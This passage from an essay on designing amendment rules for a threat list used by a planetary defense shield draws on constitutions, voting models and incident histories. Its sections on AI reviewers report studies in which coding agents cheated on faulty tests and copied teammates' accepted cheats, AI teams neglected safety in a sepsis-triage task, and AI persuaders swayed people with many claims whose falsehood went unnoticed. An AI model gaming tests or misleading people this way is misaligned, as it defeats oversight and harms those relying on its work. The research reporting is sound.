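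A threat-list body could also let a qualified outsider pause an amendment by showing how the text could hide an attack, without having to prove that it does. The petitioner could then end the pause by ruling out that attack. This would have been easy for Dual_EC_DRBG. According to Kelsey, NIST's standards already contained a way to choose P and Q that would prove nobody knew e, but apparently nobody ever used it. Such a fix would take away a dishonest petitioner's back door while placing little burden on an honest one.

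### AI reviewers with the same blind spots

A threat-list body that receives hundreds of technical requests a year would probably want AI models to review them, but models from different companies may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined this in two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In one set, covering 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As Kim and colleagues note, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

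Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges. They were unanimous on a third of the questions, and those verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for unanimous verdicts from independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

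Samples of ten human answers were equivalent to four to six independent judges. This comparison favors humans because Kohli defined the correct answer as the one most human annotators chose, so a mistake shared by most annotators would be scored as correct.

Larger panels add little. Li and colleagues' 32 models still counted as only about two votes by a similar measure. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, measured 2.6 effective votes from 21 combinations of models and prompts. Its panel still beat every individual judge, so a small effective number doesn't make a panel worthless. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

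That last figure suggests using AI reviewers as alarms instead of voters, with a human check whenever one of them objects. In Kohli's data, the nine models disagreed on 681 of 1,000 questions, all of which people would have had to check. The remaining 319 would still have contained 29 errors.

These tests used short questions with fixed answers, unlike a long technical amendment, and many of the models tested are now out of date. Newer models are more accurate, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that greater accuracy makes models more independent.

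### AI reviewers in teams

AI reviewers that work together can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

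Catching the cheat only partly solved the problem. When Vaid added an AI reviewer, the reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and two after a second. The warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat.

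These agents were writing code, not reviewing it, so the results may not fully apply to a review panel. But they suggest that each AI reviewer should record its verdict before seeing the others', and that warnings should reach every reviewer at once. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If a body used that model for every review, however, all its reviewers would have the same blind spots.

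A team can also be less careful than one agent because each member assumes safety is somebody else's job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The agents could not both catch nearly every case and stay within the budget. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team of nine agents built the program than when a single agent did. The drop was about 35 points for two other highly capable models and five points or less for two less capable ones.

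Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the danger or try to fix it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a named safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it. On a second task, a news recommender, the gap was smaller and these behaviors explained it less well. All the models came from one company, Anthropic.

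This is a reason for the nine members to make one lead reviewer responsible for each amendment as a whole, including how it interacts with the rest of the list. Otherwise, a biologist might approve an exemption's biology and an engineer might approve its engineering without anyone noticing that it overlaps with another exemption. But a named lead gives an adversary an obvious person to bribe. The body could choose the lead by lot after the petition arrives, and let the lead delay an amendment but not approve one alone.

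### Persuading the human reviewers

Human reviewers who don't share the AI models' blind spots may still be persuaded by those models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including champion debaters who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. Each tried to change a stranger's mind about a British policy issue in a text conversation. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further.

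The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it made. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. People could hardly tell when claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

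The study's participants were paid volunteers, not specialists with weeks to check the evidence. The AI still had an advantage among those who knew more about the issue, though a somewhat smaller one. A petitioner with a persuasive model could plausibly win over some of the nine members, especially on questions outside their own fields.

Limiting the length of petitions would remove much of this advantage, and so would banning private conversations between petitioners and reviewers. Written claims also give reviewers time to check them. Waiting might help too. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a body can't wait that long to add a fast-spreading threat, and an adversary could resume the conversation before the vote.

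### Telling an attack from a revision

Even well-informed reviewers have to decide what counts as evidence of an attack. Losing a vote to an industry, or seeing an industry benefit, doesn't prove capture. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Someone who alleges capture should state what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and toward the regulated industry's interests. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

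This standard would protect honest petitioners, and honest members who vote for an unpopular exemption, from critics who call every decision they dislike corrupt. But it works better for judging past decisions than for reviewing amendments before a vote. In 2007, critics of Dual_EC_DRBG could explain what a secure cryptographic standard required and how this one fell short, but they had no evidence of the NSA's intent until the leaks of 2013. A body that required evidence of intent before refusing an amendment would have accepted the algorithm.

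The members therefore need a lower standard for refusing or modifying an amendment than for punishing the petitioner. They can also ask for things that an honest petitioner can easily supply and an attacker can't.

Petitioners and reviewers could *disclose their interests*, including who pays them and who would profit from the change. Spies would lie, but a proven lie would be enough reason to cancel the amendment, without a long argument about motives.

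Petitioners could also *publish their reasons* for every number and definition in the text. If an exemption applies to replicators under 212 nanometers, the petition should explain why the limit is not 200. An unexplained number would be a warning sign, as the unexplained origin of Q was.

A reviewer who wants to refuse the amendment should have access to the data and samples. A skeptic with access to aircraft parts lists might have found the airline industry's mistake about UV-328 before the Stockholm Convention's parties agreed to eliminate the chemical. For a dangerous pathogen, the body could not publish everything, so it would have to give a few opponents confidential access and protect them from dismissal.

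In a *reversible trial*, the members could exempt a device at one sealed site for one year, after which the exemption would lapse unless they renewed it. They would not need to judge anyone's motives. An honest developer would lose some time, and an attacker would gain little. But an attacker could behave well during the trial and wait for the full exemption, and a trial of a replicator in the open ocean could not be reversed.

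None of these tests would reliably identify attackers by itself, because honest petitions would greatly outnumber hostile ones. Suppose one petition in a hundred is hostile, and a test flags 90% of hostile petitions and 10% of honest ones. Of every 1,000 petitions, it flags nine hostile ones and 99 honest ones, so only 8% of the flagged petitions are attacks. If a second test with the same error rates also flags a petition, the chance of an attack rises to 45%, and a third raises it to 88%. The extra tests help this much only if their errors are independent. An honest petitioner protecting a trade secret might fail both the test on reasons and the test on evidence, and the second failure would then barely raise the chance of an attack.

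### The price of independence

Independent reviewers often disagree, even when they are honest and competent. In the earlier jury-voting example, nine members are each right 80% of the time and vote as their evidence suggests. They keep 87% of harmless entries if removal requires unanimity, but only 8.6% if it requires six votes. If they all shared one judgment, they would keep 20% under either rule. Diversity therefore improves decisions under a six-vote rule, but under unanimity it nearly stops the body from acting. Founders who want diverse reviewers have to accept dissent as normal and choose a threshold that allows for it.

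Separate reviews also take longer. If five panels work at the same time and each takes ten days on average, the body has to wait for the slowest. That takes about 23 days on average if review times follow an exponential distribution. If the panels work one after another, the total averages 50 days. Some of this time can overlap with the waiting period, but any delay is a problem when an addition is urgent.

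Adding diverse reviewers does the most harm when every new perspective gets a veto. Scientists, industries, poorer countries and future generations could each claim a representative whose consent every amendment needs. If there are five such representatives and an adversary has an independent 10% chance of capturing each, it has a 41% chance of capturing at least one, which is enough to block a needed addition. As with the three-person veto council, requiring two objections would help, reducing the adversary's chance of blocking the addition to 8.1%.

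Those figures count only capture. A representative may also refuse consent without being captured, to win a concession for their group, as India did when it asked for a $500 million fund under the Rotterdam Convention. A right to inspect the evidence and demand a public answer would give such groups most of the benefit of review without letting any of them hold up changes to the list.

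## Separate rules for additions, removals and emergencies

Raising a single threshold for all changes makes exemptions harder to buy but also makes needed additions easier to block. *Tiered rules* set different requirements for different entries or kinds of change, so the founders can make removals harder and additions easier. Doing so hurts people whose harmless devices end up on the list.

### Tiers in constitutions

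In *Tiered Constitutional Design* (2018), Dixon and Landau propose making most constitutional provisions fairly easy to change and a few much harder. A short, rigid constitution like that of the United States is hard for a would-be autocrat to rewrite. But it is also hard to update, and in newer democracies frustrated politicians may attack the courts or replace the whole document instead. A long, flexible constitution, like those of most US states, is easier to update but also easier for an autocrat to rewrite. They doubt that a medium level of difficulty for every provision would solve the problem, because it may be too strict for a technical correction and too weak to stop a power grab.

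Under South Africa's constitution, two-thirds of the National Assembly can pass most amendments, but changing the founding values, which include regular elections and the rule of law, takes three-quarters of the Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces. A threat list might similarly place the ban on replicators that can copy themselves in nature in a higher tier, and a limit on the memory of factory replicators in a lower one.

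Drafters can spoil this design by putting so much on the higher tier that the whole text becomes rigid. They can also protect the wrong things. In California, citizens can propose a constitutional "amendment" by collecting signatures, but a "revision" first needs a two-thirds vote of the legislature. The state's supreme court reserves the harder procedure mainly for changes to the structure of government, so in 2009 it upheld a popular vote that had ended same-sex marriage in the state. Dixon and Landau think this is nearly the reverse of what the rule should be, because a popular vote is most useful against politicians who protect their own power and most dangerous when a majority uses it against a vulnerable minority.

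Politicians can also get around a well-chosen tier. A government that cannot amend the guarantee of free speech might take over the media regulator, or weaken the courts and then sue its critics. Dixon and Landau therefore prefer to protect a broad principle, such as the constitution's "fundamental structure", with perhaps a few precise rules alongside it. But whoever interprets a broad principle can send a change through the easier procedure.

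In Ecuador, the Constitutional Court made a change easy to pass and very hard to reverse by controlling how it was labeled. The constitution requires a harder procedure for changes to the fundamental structure, and the hardest, a constituent assembly, for any restriction of rights. In 2014, the court let President Rafael Correa's allies abolish presidential term limits through the easiest procedure, partly on the reasoning that the change expanded rights by letting voters choose from more candidates. When the next president, Lenin Moreno, wanted to restore the limits, there was a serious risk that the court would call this a restriction of rights and require a constituent assembly. He used a legally questionable maneuver to schedule a referendum before the court could rule, and voters restored the limits in 2018.

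Colombia's constitution had no such clear tiers, yet its Constitutional Court stopped President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. The independence of the people who apply the rules seems to matter more than the wording. Public pressure can also help. In 2017, Paraguay's Senate tried to let the president run again by using the easier procedure, although the constitution required the harder one. The lower house rejected the change after mass protests.

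### Five votes to add, seven to remove

Suppose the nine members need five votes to add an entry and seven to remove one. If an adversary has an independent one-in-ten chance of capturing each member, the threshold sums used earlier give these risks:

| Failure | Six votes for everything | Five to add, seven to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful removal passes | 0.0064% | 0.0003% |
| Needed addition fails | 0.83% | 0.089% |
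| Harmful addition passes | 0.0064% | 0.089% |
| Needed removal fails | 0.83% | 5.3% |

The split rule makes the first two failures, which let a real threat through, about 21 and nine times less likely. It makes the other two, which suppress something harmless, about 14 and six times more likely. The founders should accept this tradeoff if missing a threat is much worse than banning a useful device.

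Some additions, however, could do just as much harm. Five captured or mistaken members could delete "artificial" from the first entry and so turn the shield against soil bacteria. A state might also want the shield to destroy a rival's crops. The founders could require seven votes for any addition that covers living things already found in nature.

They also need a test to decide which rule applies, or an adversary will present a removal as something else. If changing the ban on wild replicators takes seven votes but changing the glossary takes five, five captured members can narrow the ban by redefining "replicator". A strict test would treat a change as an addition only if the new list covers everything the old one did. That redefinition would fail the test, and so would an amendment that added ten pathogens and exempted one. Dixon and Landau note that politicians often bundle harmful constitutional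 changes with popular ones, and suggest allowing only one subject per amendment. The members could likewise vote on the exemption separately. A computer could apply the test to a list of exact genetic sequences, but people would have to judge written descriptions, and an adversary could try to capture those people.

The waiting periods can differ too. The earlier delay model gave a best wait of about 3.2 days when each day of delay to a sound amendment cost one unit. Removals can usually wait at much less cost, because a developer who has spent years on a device loses little by waiting another week. If each day costs only 0.01 units and nothing else changes, the best delay becomes

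$$D^* = \frac{1}{0.5}\ln\frac{0.01 \times 0.5 \times 1000}{0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 12.4 \text{ days}$$

By then, examiners will have found 99.8% of hostile removals, compared with 80% after 3.2 days. If delaying an addition loses more than about five units a day, the best delay is zero.

The drawback of these rules is that harmless entries accumulate, even when every member is honest. Suppose each of the nine members judges a device correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, and votes accordingly. Of 1,000 harmless devices proposed for the list, about 20 would get the five votes needed to add them. If the developers of all 20 later petitioned for removal, about five would fail to get the required seven votes. If every decision required six votes instead, the members would list about three harmless devices, and there would be only about a one-in-four chance that any of them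 stayed listed after petitions for removal.

Many harmless entries would never draw a petition for removal. When a ban keeps a device from being invented, nobody lobbies for it, and members who fear blame for a bad deletion are unlikely to propose one themselves.

### How hard removals can discourage additions

The risks in the table are calculated on the assumption that honest members vote for every addition they think is needed today. But a member who knows that removing an entry takes seven votes may hesitate to vote for adding one.

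Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, model this kind of caution. Members vote on the same question again and again as circumstances change, and their last decision stands until they agree on another. Applied to a threat list, a member gains θ in any period in which an entry is on the list and loses θ in any period in which it is off. θ can be negative, and it varies from one period to the next. Let V_on and V_off be the values the member places on the future if the entry starts the next period on or off the list, and let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight given to that future. The member votes to list when

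$$\theta + \delta V_{\text{on}} > -\theta + \delta V_{\text{off}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \theta > \frac{\delta}{2}\,(V_{\text{off}} - V_{\text{on}})$$

A member who thought only about today would vote to list a threat whenever θ, the net benefit of listing it now, was above zero. A member who fears that others will later refuse to remove the entry expects a better future if it stays off the list. That member votes to list only when θ exceeds some positive threshold, and so sometimes votes against an entry that would do good today.

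This caution reinforces itself, because if each member expects the other to be stubborn, the current position will probably last longer, which gives both more reason to fight over it. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo*, give an example in which two members' interests conflict 43% of the time but they vote differently 92% of the time. They also found that even members with nearly identical preferences can stop agreeing altogether if they care enough about the future.

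The 2011 paper also examines a rule much like five to add and seven to remove. Two of three members can adopt a policy, but dropping it takes all three. In the example, the member whose vote decides adoption leans against the policy on average. Under simple majority rule, the policy is in force 31% of the time. The lopsided rule would raise this to 45% if members voted only on the policy's present merits. When they also consider the future, the policy is in force only 0.04% of the time, even though the rule was designed to favor it.

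That example is extreme, but Dziuda and Loeper (2018) reached the same general conclusion with a model of lawmaking in *Dynamic Pivotal Politics*. In their model, strategic voting works against any bias in the voting rule. They think other researchers have overestimated the effect of budget rules that make spending harder to raise than to cut, because a legislator who expects trouble restoring a program may refuse to cut it in good times.

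If the nine members are ranked from most to least eager to list things, an addition under the split rule needs the fifth member's consent and a removal needs the third's. The fifth member therefore has to worry that the third will later refuse to undo an addition. With six votes for everything, the deciding members are the sixth and the fourth, who are also two places apart, so the split rule need not make members much more cautious than before. Requiring eight votes for removals would widen the gap to three places. With five votes for everything, the fifth member decides both additions and removals, and so does not have this worry.

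The effect should be strongest when the evidence for a threat is doubtful. Members who can see a pathogen killing people will probably list it no matter how hard it would be to remove later. But the shield also has to stop weapons that have not yet done visible harm, and the evidence about those will often be doubtful.

### Entries that expire and defaults that reverse

One remedy is to make entries expire unless the members renew them. A member can then vote for an addition without worrying that a few colleagues will keep it on the list forever. Dziuda and Loeper show that when the starting position no longer depends on the last vote, members vote on the present merits of each proposal. Their 2011 paper cites 24 US states that automatically close certain agencies, boards or committees unless legislators renew them.

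The starting position still has to be sensible. Legislators can reopen an agency that closed because they could not agree, but if the entry for a lethal pathogen lapses, someone may release the pathogen before the members can restore the entry.

Expiry also helps anyone trying to weaken the list. If renewal takes five votes, an adversary with five captured members can let the entry for a dangerous threat lapse, without finding the seven votes needed to remove it. On renewal day, the body in effect returns to a rule under which five votes can either keep an entry or drop it. The adversary also knows the date years in advance and gets another chance at every renewal.

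The members could instead reverse the default only after an independent review, as the United Nations does with its sanctions list for people and groups linked to al-Qaida, often called the 1267 list. A committee of Security Council members manages the list by consensus, so a single country could once block a removal. The Council created an Ombudsperson in 2009 to review removal requests, and in 2011 it reversed the default for cases in which the Ombudsperson recommends removal. In those cases, as a delegate told the Council, the committee now "needs consensus for keeping individuals on the list". Otherwise the name comes off, although a committee member can refer the case to the full Council.

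At the same meeting, the Council moved the Taliban to a separate list (United Nations, 2011). The Ombudsperson has no role for that list, so the reversed default applies to only part of the original list.

According to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 70 of the first 100 requests to complete the process succeeded, removing 65 people and 28 organizations from the list. This suggests that the list had accumulated many names that the committee's members would not unanimously defend. It doesn't prove that the original entries were mistakes, because people can change and those with the best cases were perhaps the most likely to apply.

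The same method can be adapted to the nine members by adding a reviewer whom an adversary also has a one-in-ten chance of capturing. Honest reviewers and members make no mistakes, and seven members can still remove an entry without the reviewer:

| How an entry leaves the list | Dangerous entry is lost | Harmless entry stays |
|---|---|---|
| Seven members vote to remove it | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| It expires unless five members renew it | 0.089% | 0.089% |
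| A reviewer recommends removal and fewer than five members object | 0.0092% | 0.61% |
| A reviewer recommends removal and at least one member does not object | 6.1% | 0.53% |

The last row is closest to the UN's rule. It would be reckless for a planetary defense, because an adversary would need to win over only the reviewer and one member to get a threat removed. The UN can relist a name it removed by mistake, but a replicator can't be recalled once it has been released. Letting five members overrule the reviewer is much safer and removes harmless entries almost as well.

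The founders could use a different method for each tier. Minor entries could expire, the reviewer could handle most of the rest, and a few entries for the worst weapons could always require seven votes.

Dixon (2022), in *Constitutional Designment and Amendment*, suggests that constitutions could instead be difficult to amend for the first 10 or 15 years and easier after that. This protects the original bargain while people get used to it. On a threat list, removing an entry might take seven votes during the entry's first ten years and five afterwards. No entry would lapse just because members missed a deadline. But some threats do not fade with time, and a fixed schedule would make the entry for a dangerous old pathogen as easy to remove as the entry for an obsolete machine.

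### Who acts in an emergency

Even a five-vote addition can take too long if members have to meet first. In Elem and Talmon's blockchain cases, key holders needed about 30 minutes to contain a problem, councils needed up to 90 minutes, and full votes took days or weeks.

Those differences matter a great deal against a threat that doubles every 100 seconds, as in Kurzweil's estimate for replicators. The fast second stage he describes takes about 50 doublings. After 30 minutes, the replicators have doubled 18 times and reached about one four-billionth of their final number. After 60 minutes, they have reached 1/16,384 of it, and after 90 minutes the stage is over. Elem and Talmon count these times from detection, so any delay in noticing the attack adds to them.

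Elem and Talmon's formula for the expected cost of an emergency arrangement m weighs this speed against distrust and disruption:

$$\text{Cost}(m) = C(m) + \sum_{h} \Pr[h]\,\bigl(T(m)\,D(h) + B(m)\bigr)$$

C(m) is the trust people lose because arrangement m concentrates power, whether or not an emergency occurs. For each type of incident h, Pr[h] is its probability and D(h) is the damage it does per hour. T(m) is the time the arrangement takes to contain the incident, and B(m) is the disruption the intervention causes to everyone else.

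Suppose there is a 10% chance of one incident and every arrangement causes the same disruption. Key holders act in 30 minutes and have a standing cost of 10. A council acts in 75 minutes and has a standing cost of 3. A full vote takes three days and has no standing cost. Key holders are the best choice if the incident does more than about 93 units of damage per hour, a full vote is best below about 0.4 units per hour, and a council is best in between. Elem and Talmon describe the costs of distrust and disruption as aids to thinking, since nobody can measure them with much confidence. The formula assumes that damage grows at a steady rate, so it understates the value of speed against a threat that multiplies.

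Their data are weaker evidence about which group makes better decisions. Councils had a higher average success rate than key holders, 54% against 38%, but the council figure comes from only nine cases, and the 88% for full votes comes from five. If two of the nine council cases had been complete failures instead of complete successes, councils would have done worse than key holders. Most of the five full votes dealt with recovery or followed an earlier freeze by someone else. In one, holders of 90.9% of the voting stake on the Sui network approved the recovery of stolen money that the network's operators had already frozen.

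The nine members could let any two of three emergency officers add a temporary entry, which would lapse after three days unless five members confirmed it. The officers could not remove established entries, so an adversary who gained control of them could cause disruption but could not exempt a weapon already on the list.

They would still need a way to stop a disastrous addition. If the shield started destroying soil bacteria, 12 days would be far too long to wait for a correction. The officers could be allowed to suspend any change less than a week old, which would return the shield to a list it had already used safely. But an adversary could use the same power to suspend a new entry aimed at its own weapon. If it had a 10% chance of capturing each of the three officers, it would have a 2.8% chance of controlling at least two. Five members should therefore be able to reverse the suspension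 immediately.

Emergency entries should also be narrow where possible. In Elem and Talmon's cases, freezing particular accounts or features contained problems about as well as halting whole systems, and slightly faster. But a narrow measure can miss its target. During a theft in November 2025, the Sonic network froze the suspected thief's account within two hours, but the thief still got away with 78.5% of the money by using signed permissions to move it from another address. An emergency entry that named one strain of a pathogen could similarly miss a slightly altered version.

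### When emergency powers should end

Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. Israel has repeatedly renewed a state of emergency that dates from 1948, partly because other laws came to depend on it. Dixon describes a safeguard that requires a larger majority for each extension. The nine members might need five votes to extend the officers' powers the first time, six the second and seven the third. Three members could then end the powers by refusing the third extension, but five members could still add threats through the ordinary process.

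Ending a power on a fixed date can leave operators without it when an attack comes. When thieves stole from the exchange Balancer in November 2025, its operators' power to pause the older pools had already expired. Balancer put the theft at $94.8 million and the amount recovered or protected at $45.7 million.

Some of the recovery depended on other people who still had emergency powers. StakeWise, a service whose tokens were among those stolen, had a seven-member emergency group that could destroy tokens in the thief's wallet and issue replacements. The group recovered $20.7 million this way. StakeWise's team then began a vote to give up the power. Giving it up would restore users' trust but leave nobody able to recover tokens this way after another theft.

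Elem and Talmon recommend that an emergency power end only after specific evidence of safety, such as a mathematical proof that the software is correct, and that its holders regularly seek a new mandate. A planetary defense may never meet the first condition, because nobody can prove that people will never invent new weapons. Regular renewal of the mandate is easier to apply, since new officers can take over without interrupting the power.

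### Fast additions released everywhere at once

A fast addition can also do enormous damage by accident. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting signs of hacking. The update added patterns of suspicious behavior for Falcon to look for, so it was in effect a strengthening amendment to a threat list.

The new patterns required 21 pieces of input, but the software on the computers supplied only 20. When it tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already crashed about 8.5 million computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Many of the computers crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

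CrowdStrike treated additions to the list as less risky than changes to the program. Customers could delay new versions of the program, but new patterns went to everyone at once so the software could keep up with attackers. An automatic checker approved the faulty update because the checker had a bug. CrowdStrike later began releasing new patterns in stages. If it had sent this update to 1% of the computers first and noticed the crashes before going further, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

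A shield could test an addition in a similar way by having most of its machines report what they would destroy under the new entry, without destroying it. If reports of soil bacteria came in from every continent, the members would know within minutes that they had made a mistake. Machines near a known outbreak could enforce the entry immediately while the others only reported. But if an attacker had first spread replicators thinly around the world, as Kurzweil imagined, there would be no single outbreak to contain. The officers would then have to choose between enforcing an untested entry everywhere and waiting for test results, which might take longer than the attack.

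## Changing the amendment rule and going around it

A threshold protects a list only if the threshold itself is hard to change. Suppose the nine members need seven votes to remove an entry but only five to revise their own procedures. An adversary who controls five members can lower the removal threshold to five and then delete the entry. If each member has an independent one-in-ten chance of capture, the risk of a harmful removal rises from 0.0003% to 0.089%, the same as if removal required only five votes from the start.

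California's voters took this route in 2000. State law required a two-thirds vote to approve school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot proposition. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% and passed with 53.4% of the vote, which was too little to approve a school bond under either rule. Barbera and Jackson (2000) cite the episode in *Choosing How to Choose* as an example of an inherently unstable arrangement.

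### Thresholds that survive a vote on themselves

Barbera and Jackson wanted to know which voting rules would last if voters could use each rule to replace it. They call a threshold of s votes *self-stable* if no other threshold has s voters who prefer it:

$$\#\{i : U_i(s') > U_i(s)\} < s \quad \text{for every } s' \neq s$$

Here U_i(s) is the benefit that voter i expects if decisions take s votes.

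In one of their examples, ten voters choose a threshold before they know for certain whether they will favor a future change. Four are cautious, each with a 1% chance of favoring it, and six are eager, each with a 99% chance. If exactly three voters end up supporting the change, they are almost certainly all eager. An eager voter then has slightly less than an even chance of being among the three, and so would rather the change failed. If exactly four support it, that chance rises to about two-thirds, and an eager voter would rather the change passed. So the eager voters want a threshold of four. By the same reasoning, the cautious voters want eight.

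| Current threshold | Voters who want another threshold | Can they change it? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The 4 cautious voters want it higher | Yes |
| 5 or 6 | The 6 eager voters want it lower | Yes |
| 7 | 6 want it lower and 4 want it higher | No |
| 8 | The 6 eager voters want it lower | No |

Only thresholds of seven and eight votes are self-stable. A simple majority of six would not last, because the six eager voters could use it to lower the threshold. This instability comes from the differences between voters. If all ten were equally cautious, they would all choose a simple majority, since each would expect to be in the majority.

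Some groups have no self-stable threshold. In another example, three of five voters lower the threshold from three votes to two. The other two then have enough votes to raise it back to three.

A separate, stricter rule for changing the threshold can end this cycle. Barbera and Jackson prove that a simple majority rule for ordinary decisions is always stable if changing it requires unanimity. If the number of voters is odd, agreement from all but one is enough. The common practice of requiring a simple majority for decisions and two-thirds for rule changes can be unstable. For example, if five voters are cautious and eleven are eager, the eleven have more than two-thirds of the votes and would lower the threshold.

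The nine members would then need five votes to amend the list and eight to change the voting rule. Two captured members could block any reform of the rule, and if each member had a one-in-ten chance of being captured, an adversary would hold at least two 22.5% of the time. Barbera and Jackson set out to predict which rules survive, not which are best, and they assume honest voters who differ only in how often they expect to favor change.

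The risk of capture is a simpler reason to protect the rule. If removing an entry takes seven votes and changing the removal rule takes r votes, the effective threshold for removal is the smaller of seven and r. Changing the rule should therefore take at least seven votes. Requiring more than seven wouldn't protect entries any further from deletion, because an adversary who controls seven members could delete them directly. But a rule change can outlast the capture that produced it, so it should have a longer waiting period than a single deletion.

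The rule about rule changes needs protection too, and so does any rule that protects it. The founders can avoid an endless series of such rules by making one rule apply to itself, so that changing any part of the procedure, including that rule, takes seven votes. Article V of the US Constitution forbids depriving a state of its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but it does not expressly protect that prohibition from amendment. Lawyers still debate whether one amendment could repeal the prohibition and a second could then take away a state's equal vote.

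### Hungary's two-thirds majorities

The procedure also includes the rules that decide who votes. Two-thirds of Hungary's single-chamber parliament can amend the constitution. In 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote and more than two-thirds of the seats. A clause from 1995 required four-fifths of parliament to approve the procedure for drafting a new constitution, but a two-thirds vote could repeal it. Fidesz repealed the clause within months and adopted a new constitution in 2011 without any opposition party's support.

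Fidesz also rewrote the election law, but the new law still gave the winner far more seats than its share of the vote. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, notes that 54% of the vote gave Fidesz 67.8% of the seats in 2022. In April 2026, the same share gave 70% to its opponent, Péter Magyar's Tisza party. A party could therefore win a two-thirds majority in parliament with the support of little more than half the voters.

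Tisza has used its majority quickly. In June 2026, it limited prime ministers to eight years in office and applied the limit retroactively, which keeps Orbán from returning, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026). In July, it passed an amendment aimed at removing President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán-era appointee who could send new laws to the Constitutional Court for review. The amendment passed 139 to 6, and Fidesz boycotted the vote, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). It also limited members of parliament to 12 years, so Fidesz's parliamentary leader cannot take a seat after the next election. Tisza also introduced age limits for constitutional judges, according to n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026).

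Magyar had promised voters that he would remove Sulyok, whom he accused of failing to resist Orbán's antidemocratic measures. That may be a good reason, but a party that wanted to entrench itself would also remove reviewers and disqualify opponents. The two-thirds rule did not stop Orbán's party or Magyar's.

Tisza now wants an election system that would make it unlikely for any party to win two-thirds of the seats, according to Noviny.sk's *Maďarská strana Tisza plánuje zmenu. Chce obmedziť možnosť získať ústavnú väčšinu* (2026). That would make the constitution harder to amend without changing the amendment threshold. If Tisza wrote a new constitution first, the new system would make that constitution hard to undo.

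The government's draft law would give outsiders some part in the drafting through a 40-member body that includes the opposition, civic groups and universities. *Így készül az új alkotmány* (Gábor, 2026) reports that this body would have no power to decide and that the government would write the final text. Magyar promised in June to hold a referendum, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Мадьяр рассказал о разработке новой конституции в Венгрии* (2026). A referendum would be a stronger check than the 40-member body.

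### Precautions in Germany and Sweden

German parties tried to protect their Constitutional Court before anyone attacked it. Ordinary law, which a simple majority can change, had set the number of judges and the length of their terms, so a hostile government could have added judges of its own. In December 2024, both chambers of parliament passed a constitutional amendment by the required two-thirds, with 600 votes to 69 in the Bundestag, the lower chamber. The constitution now sets the court at 16 judges in two panels, serving single terms of 12 years.

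Each chamber elects half of the judges, and current law requires a two-thirds vote. A hostile third of one chamber could therefore keep seats empty. The amendment also lets the other chamber fill a seat if the first does not fill it in time.

However, the drafters left the two-thirds requirement for electing judges in ordinary law, so a simple majority could still abolish it and then choose judges alone. Writing it into the constitution would have closed this gap but made it harder to get around a stubborn minority. The amendment passed shortly before the February 2025 election, which left the conservatives, Social Democrats and Greens, who had all backed it, with 413 of 630 seats in the Bundestag, seven short of two-thirds.

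The nine members could adopt a similar backup. If one of the three appointing authorities left a seat empty for six months, the other two could fill it jointly. This would prevent an authority from turning the six-vote rule into a requirement for unanimity by refusing to appoint anyone.

Sweden's new two-thirds requirement for the second vote on an amendment also protects the amendment rule. Without it, a narrow majority that survived an election could have rewritten anything, including that rule. The reform won 82% of the votes cast at its own second vote, so it would have met the new requirement.

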